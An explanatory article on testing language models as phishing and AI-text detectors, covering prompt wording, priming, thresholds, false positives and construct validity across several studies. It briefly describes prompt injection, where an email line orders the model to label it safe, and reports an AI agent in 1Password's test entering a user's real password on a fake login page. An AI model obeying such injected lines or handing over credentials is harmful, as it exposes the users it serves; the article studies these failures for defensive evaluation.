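# Testing language models on phishing and AI-written text without giving them a list of signs

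## How language models are used to judge emails and texts

Phishing messages pose as legitimate to get the reader to click, pay, install something or reveal information. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) cite this count at the start of *JEV vs. LLMs*, a comparison of four email classifiers.

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word. It can then answer questions in ordinary language. Anyone can paste in an email and ask whether it is phishing, or paste in an essay and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. The question and the pasted text together are called the prompt.

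Whether a text is phishing and whether a language model wrote it are questions with independent answers, even though the model being tested handles both by reading a text and returning one of two labels. A language model may have drafted an honest newsletter, for example, or a person may have typed a scam. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *SoK*, a review of phishing written by language models, that human readers who recognize machine authorship have not necessarily recognized an intent to deceive.

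### What a phishing filter checks

A phishing filter blocks or flags phishing messages, and much of the evidence it uses never appears on the reader's screen. Microsoft's guide to its email filter, Defender for Office 365, describes four phases. The filter first checks the connection and rejects machines and domains with a bad record. It then checks who the sender is. Third, it checks the contents, including links and attachments. After delivery, it checks each link again when the reader clicks it, and removes messages from mailboxes if they later prove malicious.

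Checks on an email's sender rely largely on three standards: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending system adds a cryptographic signature that belongs to a domain. Neither standard checks the address that the reader sees in the "From" line, so DMARC checks that address's domain. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) specifies that a message passes only if it has passed SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the visible one, either exactly or as part of the same organisation's domain.

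Suppose an attacker controls mailer.example and sends a message that appears to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF for mailer.example, but it fails DMARC because the two domains differ. If the attacker instead registers bank-secure.example and sets up its records correctly, the message passes every check. Herr and Levine state that a pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, but not whether the message is safe. The standard does not cover lookalike domains, misleading display names or the content of the message.

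Microsoft's email filter compares links with lists of known malicious addresses, and opens attachments and suspicious links on an isolated machine to see what they do. It also tracks who normally writes to whom, which helps it detect strangers using a colleague's name. Machine-learning models examine the body text, the links and the header, the technical lines that record where a message came from. Several filters often contribute to one verdict, and Microsoft's *Understanding detection technology in the email entity page* lists such cases as "mixed analysis detection". Google describes Gmail's filtering similarly, with signals that include sender addresses and domains, the authentication of bulk senders and reports from users.

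Some such filters now use language models. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from the 2024 season, credits a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam than before. The figure is Google's own, and engineers trained the model for this job and placed it among other defences. A general model that is only asked a question has neither that training nor those defences, so it is in a much weaker position.

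### What a language model receives

A general model given only an email's sender, subject and body lacks most of the evidence described above. It has no authentication result, no record of the sending machine and no history of earlier mail between the two parties. It cannot look up or open a link unless the tester gives it a tool for that. It can still use the wording, the story, the request, the sender's address and any web address written out in full, so it can detect a mismatch between a claimed bank and an unrelated domain. It usually cannot see where a "click here" button leads, because that address is in the code behind the text, which is lost when the tester converts the email to plain text.

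Published tests differ considerably in how much of an email they give the model. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) gave its models only the subject and body, to imitate what an ordinary user sees. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), a study of people working with an AI assistant, also gave the model the header, but replaced some addresses with placeholders and hid links for privacy, which made the header less useful.

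Malik and colleagues instead used a dataset with no field for the body text. The systems received the sender, the subject, the length, whether the email had a link or an attachment, an urgency score, and a count of spelling errors. A model given an urgency score doesn't have to detect urgency itself, because someone has already chosen that sign and measured it. A test can therefore supply telltale signs through its data even when the question mentions none.

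The model receives the tester's instructions and the email as one stream of text, and an attacker can exploit this by including a line addressed to the model, such as an order to label the message safe. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) used a model to sort known phishing emails by content and told it to treat each email only as material to classify and to follow no commands inside it.

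A general model's ability to judge emails and texts likely comes from its training text, which *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes as including web pages, literature, conversations and code. Web pages include banks' advice on spotting fraud, news reports about scams, forum posts in which people paste suspicious messages they have just received, and public email collections. Developers seldom publish a full inventory of their training data, so much of this is inference, but Eilertsen and colleagues found direct evidence when their models sometimes recognised messages from the Enron collection, a large public set of emails from the collapsed energy company. A model's training data may therefore have included the test emails, which is one of several routes of contamination, meaning ways for the answers to reach the model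 before or during the test.

### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector judges whether a language model wrote a text. It usually has less information than a phishing filter, because a pasted essay has no sender to authenticate and no link to look up. Detectors therefore have only the words, which they use in three main ways.

A developer can train a classifier on labelled texts, some written by people and others by language models. The program adjusts itself until it separates the two groups, and it can then score any new text. But it learns whatever separates those particular collections, including accidental differences in topic or length, so it may do worse on text from a model or rewriting method that wasn't in its training data. Chen and colleagues saw a related weakness in phishing detectors, which they ran without retraining. One detector, SecureNet, scored 0.74 on a set of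 AI-written phishing that had gone through one rewriting procedure and 0.46 on a set that had gone through another. These scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is equivalent to guessing.

Statistical methods need no labelled collection. They run the text through a language model and record how probable the model found each word, given the words before it. A common summary is perplexity, which for a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ is

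$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

If each of four words has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If two of them instead have a probability of 1/50, the product of the four probabilities falls to 1/10,000 and the perplexity rises to 10. Language models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity counts as evidence of machine writing. It is weak evidence on its own, because a standard contract clause is also highly predictable, as is a famous speech that appeared many times in the scoring model's training data. Better methods add a comparison. Some compare the perplexity with the level expected for that kind of text, based on a second model. Others make many small changes to the wording and check whether the probability drops, since most edits to machine-written text tend to make it less probable.

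The last way is simply to ask a general model. The model answers as it would any other question, from patterns it learned in training and whatever the prompt adds. By default, it does not perform the calculation just described or look through a log of its past output. The wording of the prompt therefore matters in a way that it does not for a perplexity score.

### One email under three prompts

The following invented email is a legitimate notice from a library.

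```
From: Maple Street Library <notices@maplestreetlibrary.example>
Subject: Your loan is due tomorrow

Dear Ms Novak,
"The Salt Road" is due back tomorrow. To avoid a late fee, please
log in to your account and renew it, or return it by 6 pm.
Maple Street Library
```

A no-list prompt contains the task and the email, with neither examples nor signs:

```
Is the email below phishing or legitimate? Answer with one word.
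[library email]
```

A tester can add an indicator list, which is a written list of signs:

```
Is the email below phishing or legitimate? Answer with one word.
Signs of phishing include urgency, threats of a penalty, requests
to log in, spelling mistakes, and a sender address that does not
match the organisation.
[library email]
```

Or the tester can add a few labelled examples, which makes it a few-shot prompt:

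```
Is the last email below phishing or legitimate? Answer with one word.

Email: Your mailbox is full. Confirm your password within 24 hours
or you will stop receiving mail.
Label: phishing

Email: Lunch on Thursday has moved to 12.30. Same place as before.
Label: legitimate

Email: [library email]
Label:
```

The library notice is legitimate, but it has a deadline, a penalty and a request to log in, so a model given the list has three reasons to flag it. Only the matching sender address is evidence against flagging it. The two examples also push the model towards flagging the notice, though more subtly, because it resembles the mailbox warning more than the note about lunch. Even the first prompt is not entirely neutral, because it contains the word "phishing". Wording that indicates what a model should look for is called priming.

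The same three layouts work for AI-written text, with stock phrases or uniform sentence lengths in place of urgency and log-in requests.

Research prompts follow these patterns closely. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests models on web addresses rather than emails. Its no-list prompt is an instruction followed by a query, and its few-shot prompt adds examples between the two. The main few-shot test used six examples, three of each kind, and left them out of the test set.

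Researchers usually call a prompt without worked examples "zero-shot", but such a prompt can still include a list of signs. Eilertsen and colleagues label one experiment zero-shot although its prompt describes several categories of phishing and gives basic rules for finding them. The prompt in *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), a system by Koide, Fukushi and colleagues, also contains no worked examples, but it lists fake rewards, false account warnings, urgency and forged sender addresses, and includes instructions on where to look for them. *AdaPhish* (2025) reuses much of that wording and adds further signs, such as disposable email addresses, to reduce errors.

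In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025), "zero-shot" does mean that the model gets no list of signs. The zero-shot prompt gives the model a role, the two permitted labels and the email. The paper compares this prompt with one that lists five signs and one that tells the model to reason step by step. But the step-by-step prompt also includes a list of six signs, so any difference between its results and the zero-shot results could come from the reasoning or from the list. Because the name of a condition doesn't reliably show whether the model was given a list, one has to read the prompt to find out.

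### Counting hits and false alarms

Take ten emails, four of them phishing and six legitimate, and suppose a model gives these answers:

| | Flagged as phishing | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 phishing emails | 3 | 1 |
| 6 legitimate emails | 1 | 5 |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of phishing emails that the model correctly flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that the model wrongly flags, here 1 of 6, or about 17%. The arithmetic is the same for AI-written text, with AI-written texts in the first row and human-written ones in the second.

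Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 8 of 10 here. It doesn't distinguish missed phishing from false alarms. A model that never flagged anything would still get 6 of these 10 emails right while catching no phishing. The true positive rate isn't enough by itself either, because a model that flagged every email would have a perfect one.

Some systems return a score instead of a label, and the tester picks a threshold above which an email is flagged. If the phishing email that slipped through had scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it, but would also flag any legitimate email that had scored 0.42. Lowering the threshold can raise both the share of phishing emails caught and the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged, and it never reduces either, so both rates are needed to judge a system.

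Malik and colleagues' results show that a model with high recall can still wrongly flag many legitimate emails. Their best performer was Jev 1.13, a commercial model that returns a label and a confidence value instead of free text. On 740 phishing and 760 legitimate emails, it had an accuracy of 79.67% and a recall of 97.97%, and 71.43% of the emails it flagged were phishing. Those percentages imply that it caught 725 of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 290 of the legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 38%. These numbers are a poor guide to how the product would do on real mail, because the dataset comes from the data-sharing site Kaggle and the researchers do not call it a widely adopted benchmark. They also gave the three language models in the comparison the same prompt and did no elicitation, meaning they did not try to get the best performance out of each model.

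## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, tested two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. The prompt gave the models each email's sender address, subject and body, but no list of signs. The models rated how likely each email was to be suspicious on a scale from 0 to 100, and a rating of 50 or more counted as a flag. Claude flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones.

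The researchers didn't give the model a list of signs because they thought that would be teaching it, and they wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf model could serve as an email filter. In their conclusion, they advise organisations not to wait, because "the technology is ready and effective", but they list tests in real email filters as future work. Their score is good evidence of how Claude rated those emails, but much weaker evidence of how well a filter would work in practice.

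### Four claims behind one score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on interpreting machine-learning tests, recommends stating the intended conclusion first, because broader conclusions need more evidence. Readers of a phishing or AI-text score usually want to draw one of the four conclusions in this table.

| Claim | What a no-list score is worth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| What an ordinary user gets by asking plainly | A fair estimate if the question and the pasted text match real use, otherwise often an overestimate | Researchers ask more pointed questions and supply cleaner input |
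| The most the model can do | An underestimate, unless the model has memorised the test items | Nobody has tried to get the best out of the model |
| How well a filter in service would work | Usually an overestimate of what the model would add, and no evidence about the whole filter | Other checks already stop much of the same mail |
| Whether a message would get past real filters or pass as human | No evidence | Filters use other information, and human readers are not language models |

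A no-list prompt comes closest to what an ordinary user does, but published prompts still differ from what people are likely to type. In their basic prompt, for instance, Eilertsen and colleagues told the model that it was an email classifier and prescribed the form of the answer. Heiding and colleagues wrote theirs to resemble a query from an email filter. Someone at home might only want help with a reply and never mention suspicion. In a smaller test by Heiding and colleagues, the models detected less phishing when asked about an email's purpose than when asked whether it was suspicious. A user also has to think of asking, and 54% of the people who received the fully automated phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' study clicked the link. The test score therefore describes what happens once a user already has doubts.

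A score from a test without a list of signs is normally too low to show the most a model can do. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test of eight models acting as office assistants with access to email, a web browser and stored passwords. Without special instructions, the models scored between 35% and 92% for safe behaviour across 30 scenarios. With a 1,200-word security guide in the prompt, all eight scored between 95% and 99%. 1Password sells a password manager and gives no false alarm rate, so part of the gain could come from the assistants becoming more reluctant to act. Even so, it is hard to argue that the scores without the guide were the models' limit.

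### The case for leaving out lists and examples

If a tester compiles the list of signs after reading the phishing emails in the test set, the list gives the model part of the answer key, and the score then depends on how well the signs fit those emails. Even a list from elsewhere points out some signs the model would otherwise have to find itself, as it did with the library notice above.

Lists also go out of date. Many give spelling mistakes as a sign of phishing, but Claude rated most of the AI-written phishing in Heiding and colleagues' study as high-quality writing, so that sign would have been little help. The same study suggests that visible errors don't put readers off much either. In 11 of the 24 emails by human experts, the link accidentally ran on over the rest of the text, highlighting a large block of words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 13 of all 24, and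 only one recipient mentioned the error. The researchers caution that the difference could be chance. Signs of AI writing probably age in a similar way. Claude was better at recognising emails by GPT-3.5 than emails by newer models, so a list based on GPT-3.5's writing would likely miss much of the text from later models.

The same additions can help one model and not another. When Eilertsen and colleagues added worked examples to their basic prompt, accuracy on 100 emails rose from 90% to 92% for Phi-4, fell from 96% to 92% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and stayed at 97% for GPT-4o-mini. The changes amount to two and four emails, so they are weak evidence by themselves. In 1Password's test, Claude Opus 4.6 came first without the guide and second with it, while Gemini 3 Flash moved from third to first. Meller concludes that using guidance is a different skill from noticing threats unaided, though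 the gaps behind the new order are small. More importantly for a tester, the guide shrank the spread between models from 57 points to 5, which would hide most of the difference in what they notice without help.

Finally, ordinary users rarely list the signs of phishing in their prompts, since a person who could list them would have less need to ask. This is a strong reason to test without a list when the claim is about such users, but it doesn't apply when the claim is about a product that security engineers will configure.

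### The case against

A low score may mean that the model misread the task. The smallest model in Eilertsen and colleagues' test, Qwen (7B), scored 44% without examples and 2% with them. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so poor judgement of emails cannot explain the 2%. The researchers report that Qwen sometimes failed to answer in the required format, and such answers scored zero even if the model had judged the email correctly. Format errors may also have lowered the 44% score.

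The wording can also leave unclear what counts as a positive answer. An aggressive but honest advertisement may be "suspicious" without being phishing, and a phishing email may not seem suspicious if it looks like a believable invitation to join a research project. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that Heiding and colleagues had sent to real people. Its average rating was 32 for those emails and 22 for the legitimate ones, which suggests that it detected some difference but rarely rated the AI-written emails above the threshold of 50. A tester can reduce this problem by defining phishing in the prompt, which tells the model what counts as phishing without pointing to any feature of the email.

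The other objection is that real deployments use instructions. ChatSpamDetector and AdaPhish, two systems described earlier, both list signs of phishing in the prompt. Anyone who builds a filter around a language model will try several sets of instructions and keep what works, so testing without a list measures a setup that few organisations would use.

Some guidance doesn't give away the answers. 1Password's guide mentions none of the test scenarios. One of its rules is to read a web address from right to left, before opening it, to see who controls the domain. A model following this rule still has to reach its own verdict, whereas "urgency is a sign of phishing" comes close to giving it the verdict for any urgent email. The argument that guidance supplies the answers therefore applies much more strongly to lists of surface features than to instructions like this one.

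On balance, the no-list prompt is the right main condition for a claim about ordinary users and a useful baseline for other claims. Testing both with and without a list is inexpensive. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of screening 1,000 emails at $3 to $9, depending on the model.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

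In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of them for full review. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the task it set, how it scored answers and what its creators concluded.

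Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The review is limited because it leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and because agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two reviewers read (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

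Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In a phishing test, the phenomenon is the ability to recognise a message that poses as legitimate, the task is to label plain text, and the metric is usually the share of correct labels. Qwen failed at the task, but its result is little evidence of how well it recognises such messages. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the answer format separately and allowing retries, which would have helped here.

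A model can also succeed at the task without the ability being tested. Eilertsen and colleagues took their legitimate emails from the Enron collection and their phishing emails from two other collections, so a model could in principle separate them by period or subject matter without judging intent. The researchers removed emails that gave away their source, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

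The problem is worse for AI-written text in Heiding and colleagues' dataset. They also asked the models, again without a list, how likely it was that an AI system had written each email. They describe the answers as fairly good, though less accurate than the suspicion ratings. But all 301 AI-written emails in the set were phishing. A model that recognised phishing perfectly but knew nothing about authorship could call every phishing email AI-written and every legitimate one human-written. It would be right about those 301 emails and the 18 legitimate ones, and wrong only about the 62 phishing emails from archives, an inbox and human experts, assuming that people wrote all of those. Its accuracy on authorship would be 84%.

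The researchers asked about suspicion and authorship in separate calls so that one answer would not influence the other. Separate calls don't help if the same features of the email drive both answers. A valid test of authorship would need honest emails written by language models as well as phishing written by people, so that a model could not use one property as a stand-in for the other.

With enough models, a tester can check statistically whether a test measures something other than what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Tests of the same ability should produce more similar rankings than tests of different abilities, but often they didn't. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.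 In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

A tester could use the same method here, comparing how a phishing test ranks models with how a different phishing collection and an unrelated yes-or-no task rank them. If the unrelated task's ranking matched more closely, the phishing score would probably reflect general ability or skill with the format. Disagreement between two phishing tests would be harder to interpret, because two benchmarks can define the same concept differently and both be valid, as Desai and colleagues note.

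### Why a verdict on the text cannot stand in for a filter

Heiding and colleagues sent some of their emails to real people through ordinary mail systems, which allows an unusually direct comparison between language models and spam filters. Claude flagged all 51 of the AI-written emails from that experiment and GPT-4o flagged 15%, but the recipients' spam filters blocked none of them. A researcher who used Claude as a substitute for those filters would have predicted that no email would get through. A researcher who used GPT-4o would have predicted that 85% would, which is closer to what happened, but only because GPT-4o missed most of the emails.

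The filters had fewer warning signs to detect than they would in a real attack. The researchers had bought new domains and exchanged a few emails with themselves to build a record of normal use. The links in the phishing emails led to a harmless page about the study, so a filter that opened them would have found nothing malicious. However, filters did block several older phishing emails in a pilot because of their content, and the researchers dropped those emails because they were studying people's reactions rather than filters. The experiment therefore gives a poor estimate of how often filters fail, but it shows that a model's verdict and a filter's decision can differ completely for the same message.

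Filters also differ greatly. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* is a peer-reviewed test of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. According to a summary from Teesside University, Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. No single verdict on the text could predict all three results. Finding out whether a message gets past a particular filter requires sending it through that filter.

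Companies that compare working filters use a different measure. Microsoft (2026) counts the serious threats that each product misses per 1,000 users, using threats from real traffic instead of invented ones. It also compares its own filter alone with the same filter plus another company's product, and includes malicious mail that its filter removes after delivery. The ranking deserves some caution because Microsoft's own product came first, but Microsoft is right to measure what an extra layer adds. Suppose an existing filter stops 90 of 100 phishing emails and a language model, working alone, would catch 85 of the same 100. The 15 that the model misses could include all ten that the filter let through. Adding the model could therefore stop anywhere from zero to ten more emails, and we can't tell how many from its score alone.

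Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a chain of individually sound inferences can be unsound as a whole. A model may recognise phishing when asked, and a system that acts on correct verdicts may protect its users, but the model must also reach its verdict before the system acts. Meller told Help Net Security, "Every frontier AI model can identify a phishing page when you ask it to". In his company's test, Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a fake company login page, entered the user's real password, and only then explained that the address was a lookalike.

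Whether AI-written text would pass as human is likewise a question about readers. A model's failure to identify the author doesn't show that people would fail too, and its success may depend on patterns that no reader would notice. The click rates in Heiding and colleagues' study don't answer the question either, because a person can trust an email without having any view on who or what wrote it.

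### Which mistake does more harm

A model that recognises phishing can help attackers as well as defenders. Heiding and colleagues point out that ratings of an email's quality and relevance can speed up the choice of templates for future phishing. An attacker could likewise use suspicion ratings to discard every draft that a model flags. The same test can therefore assess both a dangerous ability and a defence, but caution means not underestimating the model in the first case and not overestimating it in the second.

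If the worry is misuse, a falsely low score is the more serious mistake. Someone who saw GPT-4o flag 15% of the emails might decide it was useless for vetting drafts, and an attacker with a better prompt could then prove them wrong. A prompt without a list of signs tends to produce falsely low scores, so a test for misuse also needs a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance.

If a model will be used as a defence, a test score that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. An organisation that believes a model catches 97% of phishing may relax other checks, or its employees may trust whatever the model lets through. A score that is too low might lead the organisation to reject a useful tool, but it can correct that later. With AI-text detectors, the dangerous error is often underestimating the false positive rate, because people who wrote their own work then have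 to defend themselves against accusations.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold. The evidence required depends on how severe the errors are, who bears them, and whether they are reversible. The paper also warns against letting strength in one respect make up for a serious weakness in another.

A no-list score can overstate how well a model would work as a defence. Leaving out the instructions tends to lower the score, but memorised emails or an easy test set can raise it by more, and a small sample can make a false positive rate look better than it is. Claude wrongly flagged no legitimate emails, but it was tested on only 18, all from the researchers' own inboxes. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have about a 15% chance of flagging none of 18.

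## Wording the question and setting the threshold

Claude's 97.25% depended on one question and one threshold. Heiding and colleagues had first compared two ways of asking in a smaller test.

### Asking about intention or suspicion

In the third quarter of 2024, the researchers gave 20 emails to five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B. Five were spam from the researchers' own inboxes, five were phishing emails written by human experts, five were phishing emails written by the researchers' AI tool, and five were legitimate. The models received only the text, without logos or images, and the researchers reset them after each email so that one answer couldn't affect the next.

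Each model had to describe the email's intention, rate how suspicious it was from 1 to 10, and recommend a reply. Only the question about suspicion primed the model. The researchers expected this to make a difference because people are also more attentive when asked whether an email looks suspicious than when reading their inbox as usual.

As a group, the five models did much better with priming. Claude judged all 20 emails correctly when asked whether they were suspicious. Some of these emails had fooled human recipients, according to an earlier version of the study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

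An older experiment by some of the same researchers gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, tested GPT-4, Claude 1, Google's Bard and a chatbot based on Llama 2 on 16 phishing emails and four legitimate ones. Some of the phishing followed the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for making deceptive messages credible and relevant to the reader. Claude performed best, and the paper's text gives its results with and without priming for three groups of four emails:

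| Phishing emails | Caught when asked for the intent | Caught when asked about suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Written by GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Over these 12 emails, priming raised the number caught from 5 to 11. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), an article in Harvard Business Review, similarly reports that priming more than doubled the likelihood of detection. The article mentions Claude 2 and 20 phishing emails, so it may describe a slightly different run. The journal version of the experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and colleagues, 2024), still refers to Claude 1 and 20 emails in total.

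The whole gain in the table came from the emails written by GPT-4. One of the ordinary phishing emails threatened to restrict the reader's account within 72 hours, and a model hardly needs a hint to find that suspicious. The GPT-4 emails were mostly polite offers and announcements.

The two questions differ in the form of their answers as well as in the use of the word "suspicious." The question about intent produces a description, which someone must then judge as a detection or a miss. If an email offers students a Starbucks gift card, a model could reply that the sender wants students to claim a gift card, which is accurate but would count as a miss. The question about suspicion produces a number, which can reflect partial doubt. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the form of the answer rather than the word "suspicious."

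A tester could isolate the effect of priming by changing only the question's wording and keeping the same answer format. One version could ask how likely the email is to be suspicious and the other how likely it is to be legitimate, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The tester would subtract the second answer from 100 and compare the result with the first answer. A consistent difference would be due to the wording.

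### False alarms under priming

Heiding and colleagues report that some models in the 2024 tests, such as Mistral, produced extensive false positives when primed, so their summary is too broad when it states that priming did not increase false positive rates. The claim does hold for Claude, which passed all five legitimate emails when primed. The Harvard Business Review article makes a more careful claim about the older experiment, that false positives did not increase "significantly", but four legitimate emails are too few to detect anything but a very large increase.

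Five legitimate emails are also too few to measure the false positive rate reliably. A model that wrongly flags one legitimate email in ten would still classify all five correctly about 59% of the time. The larger test used only the question about suspicion, so it has no unprimed false positive rate for comparison.

Mistral's false alarms matter because priming can raise the detection rate in two ways. It can lead a model to use evidence that it otherwise wouldn't, which raises its ratings mainly for phishing, or it can raise the model's ratings for all messages, including legitimate ones.

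Suppose a model rates three legitimate emails 10, 20 and 30, and three phishing emails 35, 45 and 60. With a threshold of 50, it catches one phishing email and raises no false alarms. Then suppose priming adds 25 to every rating. The phishing emails rise to 60, 70 and 85, so the model catches all three, but the legitimate email rated 30 rises to 55 and becomes a false alarm. Keeping the original question and lowering the threshold to 25 would have produced the same verdicts, so priming tripled the detection rate without making the model better at telling phishing from legitimate mail.

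A tester can distinguish these two effects only if the legitimate emails resemble the phishing emails, and in the 2023 experiment they didn't resemble them closely enough. Three of the phishing emails were versions of a notice that a station near the university would close for two weeks in July, and they directed readers to the shuttle service for a timetable. Claude flagged all three when primed. The legitimate emails were an update to the privacy policy of Strava (a fitness app), a financial newsletter, an invitation to try a new cocktail, and a welcome message from Starbucks's rewards scheme. None was a real transport notice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Claude would have flagged one too.

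Heiding and colleagues point out that only the intention distinguishes a good phishing email from a marketing email. If nothing in the text reveals that intention, a model can catch more phishing only by flagging more messages of that kind, including legitimate ones. The best remedy is to pair the phishing with real messages on the same subjects, such as a gift-card offer from a real shop for every fake one.

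### The test on 381 emails

For the larger test, Heiding and colleagues kept only Claude and GPT-4o, the two most promising models. They asked each model "How likely would you say it is that this email is suspicious" and requested a percentage, "e.g. 50 for 50%". They used function calling, which makes a model return its answer in a fixed form, in this case a whole number from 0 to 100. This made the answers easy to compare and avoided the kind of formatting failure that ruined Qwen's score in the test by Eilertsen and colleagues. But a model that has to return only a number can't work through the email in writing first, which might make it less accurate.

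The prompt in the larger test listed no signs of phishing, but it still helped the model by asking about suspicion. The researchers' 2023 paper had contrasted this kind of question with asking a model to look at an email "without guidance". By that standard, Claude was given guidance when it scored 97.25%.

Two details of the prompt make the ratings harder to interpret. The example number, 50, is also the threshold, so a model that copies the example when unsure flags the email. The question is also about likelihood, but the ends of the scale are labelled "not suspicious" and "extremely suspicious", which suggests a degree. A rating of 60 could mean either a 60% chance that something is wrong or that the email is moderately suspicious. A tester can avoid both problems by leaving out the example, defining phishing in the prompt, and asking for the probability that the email is phishing.

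The results at a threshold of 50 were as follows.

| Emails | Number | GPT-4o: average rating | GPT-4o: flagged | Claude: average rating | Claude: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 22 | 11% | 15 | 0% |
| AI-written, sent to real people | 51 | 32 | 15% | 83 | 100% |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 24 | 2% | 79 | 100% |
| Written by o1-preview | 50 | 28 | 4% | 81 | 100% |
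| Written by GPT-4o | 50 | 34 | 14% | 83 | 100% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 84 | 100% |
| Written by Llama 3.1 | 50 | 38 | 22% | 84 | 100% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 63 | 69% | 76 | 81% |
| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 52 | 55% | 81 | 100% |

All ten emails that Claude missed were ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected it to identify easily. GPT-4o, by contrast, did best on ordinary phishing. Based on its rates, it caught about 96 of the 363 phishing emails, or 26%.

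The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of emails. Of the 363 phishing emails, 301 were AI-written, and the researchers produced them all with the same prompt template. Claude was far ahead on those emails but led by only 12 points on ordinary phishing. If half the phishing had been ordinary and half AI-written, Claude would have scored about 91% and GPT-4o about 44%.

The researchers aren't sure why Claude had trouble with ordinary phishing. Some of these emails may not have fit the category well. Part of the group came from a 2007 collection of phishing and spam, and a model could reasonably rate a plain advertisement as not very suspicious.

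Alternatively, the AI-written emails may have had a giveaway in common. When asked to explain its ratings, Claude often mentioned the sender's address and other sender details. If these were similar across the tool's emails, they could account for most of Claude's 301 correct answers. Repeating the test with the addresses hidden, or with equally unfamiliar addresses on the legitimate emails, would show how much the result depended on the addresses.

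### What a different threshold would change

Heiding and colleagues chose 50 as the threshold because it is the midpoint of the scale. This is better than trying several thresholds and reporting the best result, but it can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-4o may have rated many phishing emails higher than legitimate ones but still below 50.

Its average ratings suggest that this is true for some groups. Legitimate emails averaged 22, while emails by Llama averaged 38 and those by GPT-3.5 averaged 50. A threshold in the 30s would probably catch many more of the Llama and GPT-3.5 emails. Emails by Claude and o1-preview are much harder to catch because they averaged only 24 and 28. Catching most of them would probably require a threshold in the low 20s, close to the average for legitimate mail.

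The typical difference between the two groups was somewhat larger than the two points in the table, because GPT-4o rated two of the 18 legitimate emails at least 50, which raised that group's average. The other 16 averaged at most about 19. Only one of the 50 emails by Claude reached 50, and the other 49 averaged about 23. A threshold of 21 could separate most of the emails if the ratings within each group were close together, but very few if they were widely spread.

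The averages do set one firm limit. Because no rating can be negative, the share of emails that reach a threshold *t* can't be larger than the average rating divided by *t*. This is known as Markov's inequality:

$$\text{share of emails rated } t \text{ or higher} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average rating}}{t}$$

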